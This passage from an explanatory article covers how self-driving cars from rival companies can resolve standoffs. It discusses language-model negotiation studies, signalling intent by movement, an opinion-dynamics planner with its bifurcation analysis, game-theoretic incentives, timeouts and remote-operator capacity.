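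| Tests completed without fault | All | Junctions | Merging | Changing lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language negotiation** | 80% | 72% | 92% | 50% |
| **Fixed rules** | 72% | 72% | 90% | 25% |

With negotiation switched off, the language system succeeded in only 13% of tests, so the cars needed some way to coordinate. But fixed rules worked as well as negotiation at junctions and almost as well at merges. Negotiation helped mainly with lane changes, where priority is perhaps less obvious, and only when cars negotiated just with those they might collide with. Without that limit, the cars kept stopping and completed none of the tests.

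All the cars in those tests ran the same system. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing drivers that don't know each other, using language-model drivers that had not practised together. They mostly failed, and letting them exchange messages didn't reliably help. With messages, their success rate fell from 66% to 47% at a highway exit but rose from zero to 33% at a highway merge.

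Cui and colleagues then let the drivers discuss each failed run and agree on a joint strategy. Success rose to 93% at the merge and 81% at the exit. The drivers had trouble understanding each other's long messages, so they settled on short words such as "hold" and "go".

Those words work because the cars learned them together. If another company's car received "hold", it might take the word as an order to wait when the sender meant that it was waiting itself, and both would stop. Cars that share a language can therefore still have incompatible conventions. More capable models may avoid these misunderstandings, since the untrained drivers used GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model. GPT-4o mini also needed about 10 seconds for each half-second of driving, although a compact model trained to copy the finished strategy took less than half a second. *CoLMIN* (2026), which proposes its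 own negotiation system, argues that earlier methods still don't adequately handle agreement among several moving cars.

### Signalling by movement

A car without a radio link can make its intentions clearer by acting on them early. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 40 metres from a narrow stretch, and intends to yield. It could hold its speed for two seconds and then brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, but during those two seconds the oncoming driver can't tell whether the car will stop. If the car instead brakes at half that rate from the start, it stops in the same place but has already slowed to 7.5 metres per second after two seconds. It reaches the stopping point two seconds later, which doesn't delay it if it would have had to wait there anyway.

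A car can creep forward to signal that it intends to go. But as the 2007 race showed, other software may not recognise that a slow-moving car is trying to do this.

To use such signals, a planner has to infer intent while the encounter is happening. Suppose it starts with no idea whether an oncoming car will yield. From its training data, it estimates that 80% of yielding cars slow down at this point, compared with 20% of cars that mean to go. If the oncoming car slows down, the probability that it will yield rises from 50% to:

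0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 94%.

These estimates depend on the other car's driving style. Suppose a rival company's cars always slow down before a narrow street, even when they plan to go first. Their slowing carries no information, so the correct probability that they will yield is still 50%, but a planner trained on human drivers would estimate it at 80%. The best protection is to keep watching, because a car that plans to go first will eventually have to move forward.

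### Keeping both outcomes open

Qi and colleagues, whose simulated corridor appeared earlier, designed an opinion-guided planner that starts with a set of admissible joint behaviours, meaning combinations of actions that would get both cars through. On a narrow street with one side path, the two options are for car 1 to pull aside while car 2 drives through, or the reverse. The planner keeps both available and chooses between them according to what the other car does, instead of deciding in advance who should go first.

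They set two requirements for such a strategy:

- **Robust coordination** means that the cars reach an admissible outcome with any "rational" partner. In this paper, a partner is rational if each of its actions could form part of an admissible outcome.
- **Homogeneous implementability** means that the strategy also works when both cars run identical copies of it.

Each car has an opinion, z, which is a number that starts near zero. On the narrow street, let a positive opinion mean "I drive through" and a negative one mean "I pull aside". When the cars need opposite roles, their opinions change as follows:

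dz₁/dt = −d·z₁ + ρ·tanh(κ(z₁ − z₂))

dz₂/dt = −d·z₂ + ρ·tanh(κ(z₂ − z₁))

The term with d pulls each opinion back towards zero. The other term pushes it away from the other car's opinion. The strength of that push depends on ρ, which the researchers call attention, and on the sensitivity κ, and the function tanh limits it. If the cars needed matching roles, as when choosing a side to pass on, the minus sign inside each bracket would become a plus.

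Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens to the difference between the opinions, D = z₁ − z₂:

dD/dt = −d·D + 2ρ·tanh(κD)

When D is small, tanh(κD) is approximately κD, so:

dD/dt ≈ (2ρκ − d)·D

The difference shrinks if ρ is below d/(2κ) and grows if ρ is above it. This threshold is a bifurcation, a point where a system's stable states change. Below it, both cars settle at zero and stay undecided. Above it, the only stable states are the two in which the cars have opposite roles.

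For example, if d and κ are both 1, the threshold is 0.5. With ρ at 0.4, a small difference shrinks by about 18% per unit of time. With ρ at 2, it grows about twentyfold per unit of time until the opinions level off near +2 and −2.

As argued earlier, identical programs still can't break a perfect tie. If D is exactly zero, it stays at zero. But two real cars always differ slightly in position, timing or sensor noise. A planner that treats near-ties as ties ignores those differences, whereas this one amplifies them until the cars have different roles.

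### How it works on the narrow street

To find the admissible outcomes, Qi and colleagues divide the street around the two cars into a grid of nine squares. At each step, a car can move in one of four directions or wait. It loses 1 point per step and 100 for a collision, and gains 20 for reaching its goal. A program then finds every equilibrium, meaning a pair of moves where neither car would gain by changing only its own. The method keeps all of these equilibria, whereas most methods would select one in advance. There are usually one or two, and the opinions matter only when there are two.

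Each car estimates the other's opinion, rather than receiving it by radio, by comparing the other car's movement with the movement expected from each role. Suppose noise makes car 2 seem to drift slightly towards the side path. Car 1's opinion becomes a little more positive, so it starts to drive forward. Car 2 then sees car 1 moving, its own opinion turns negative, and it pulls into the side path. This confirms car 1's estimate, and car 1 drives through. Car 2 then reverses out and continues. In other runs of the same encounter, the cars took the opposite roles.

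The researchers tested the strategy in three simulated settings:

| Setting | Opinion-guided strategy | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging from a slip road** | 100 of 100 runs against each of two kinds of driver | None tested |
| **Two robot arms sharing a table** | 20 of 20 | Fixed leader, 11 of 20; no coordination, 3 of 20 |
| **Two cars in a narrow corridor** | 100 of 100 in every pairing | From 0 to 100 of 100, depending on the pairing |

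In the merging test, some of the other drivers held a randomly chosen speed, and the rest ran the same strategy with a random bias towards one role. The robot arms had to sort cubes between two baskets without blocking each other. Giving one arm permanent priority often failed because the other arm kept waiting even when the first was delayed and couldn't move. A traffic rule could fail in the same way if the car with priority didn't detect that it could go.

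The strategy worked with every partner in the corridor, so it would probably also resolve the clash between company A's and company B's reversing rules, even if only one company adopted it. The adaptive car would reverse if the other car waited, and go ahead if the other car reversed.

These results are strong for a small simulation, but they don't show that the strategy is reliable enough for real streets. With no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

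### What the guarantee assumes

Qi and colleagues prove that their strategy works under certain conditions, but a real street may not meet all of them. The proof covers two agents choosing between two options. With three or more agents, the opinions may not settle into compatible roles, and the standoff in Austin involved three cars. The researchers did run ten cars together without a collision or deadlock, but they assumed that each car would meet only one other at a time.

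Both cars must also have the same set of admissible outcomes, which the researchers compare to the traffic conventions that drivers learn from experience. Two companies could define this set differently. If one company's planner never reverses out of a side path, pulling into one isn't an admissible outcome for its car. In the corridor test, the cars also knew each other's destinations and had the same scoring system, but rival companies don't share this information.

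Finally, the partner must take part in one of the admissible outcomes. If the Waymo in the Austin standoff mistook the Zoox for a car travelling ahead of it, it wasn't attempting either one, and an adaptive strategy in the Zoox might not have helped.

### Can a car that never yields exploit an adaptive one?

A car that never yields counts as rational in this theory, because one car driving through while the other pulls aside is an admissible outcome. The adaptive car will therefore pull aside for it every time. Qi and colleagues count this as a success, since both cars get through, but the passengers of the adaptive car's company are always the ones who wait.

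The payoffs from the narrow street show how much this matters. One unit is the cost of waiting while the other car goes, and both cars going costs 9. Two adaptive cars take opposite roles, so each loses 0.5 on average if they are equally likely to go first:

| | B adapts | B never yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A adapts** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **A never yields** | 0, −1 | −9, −9 |

This is another game of chicken, but the companies play it when they design their software. If company A's cars adapt, company B does better with cars that never yield, and vice versa.

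Adapting is still a good choice for most companies. An adaptive car loses at most 1 per meeting, while cars that guess without any convention lose 1.8 on average. Stubborn cars also have less of an advantage over adaptive cars than over cautious ones, because adaptive cars don't get stuck with one another as cautious cars do. If the rest adapt, never yielding stops being an advantage under these payoffs once about 6% of cars do it, whereas the stable share of assertive cars was 20% when the rest simply yielded.

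A company could protect itself by biasing its cars towards going first, so that they pull aside only when the other car is clearly committed. Qi and colleagues' equations already allow for such a bias. But if rival companies kept increasing the bias to match one another, their cars would become less adaptive, a form of the escalation discussed earlier.

### What to do when both cars are stuck

Every system needs a fallback for when signals and adaptation fail. The quickest is a rule for which car reverses, because it can be applied as soon as both cars have stopped. The rule has to account for whether that car has room to reverse, since going by arrival order alone would sometimes select a car that is blocked. In Austin, the Zoox backed up until a parked vehicle blocked it, and in the later standoff a second Waymo was behind the Cybercab.

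A timeout makes a car try something else after waiting for a set period. Reversing is usually safer than going, since two cars that reverse at the same time only waste effort. However, companies can end up competing to set longer timeouts. If company A's cars reverse after 10 seconds and company B's after 20, A's cars will always back up when they meet B's. A could respond by raising its timeout to 30 seconds, and each further increase would make the standoffs longer.

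Companies could avoid this by basing the timeout on each car's distance from a gap instead of its brand. Suppose a car waits 5 seconds if it is nearer to a gap than the other car and 15 seconds if it is farther away. The nearer car then normally reverses first, whichever company owns it. A small random delay would help when the distances are almost equal. The rule would work even if the other car doesn't use it, as long as that car drives forward once the way is clear.

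Remote staff can handle situations that no programmer foresaw, but they are slow and limited in number. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that some Zoox robotaxis got stuck near police activity in Las Vegas, and that freeing them took about 10 minutes even with remote assistance. The San Francisco power cut that overwhelmed Waymo's operators also knocked out mobile networks. Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, said the company had learned that its cars should sometimes proceed without waiting for a reply.

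Requests can pile up quickly. If ten operators each need two minutes per car, they can handle 300 requests an hour. If 600 arrive in the first hour, 300 cars will still be waiting at the end of it, and the last one will wait another hour. A standoff between two companies' cars is even harder to resolve, because each company's team controls only its own car. Both teams might tell their cars to reverse, or each might wait for the other to act. A direct phone line between the two control rooms would be a simple way to prevent this, and the companies could set one up without a radio standard or any change to their driving software.
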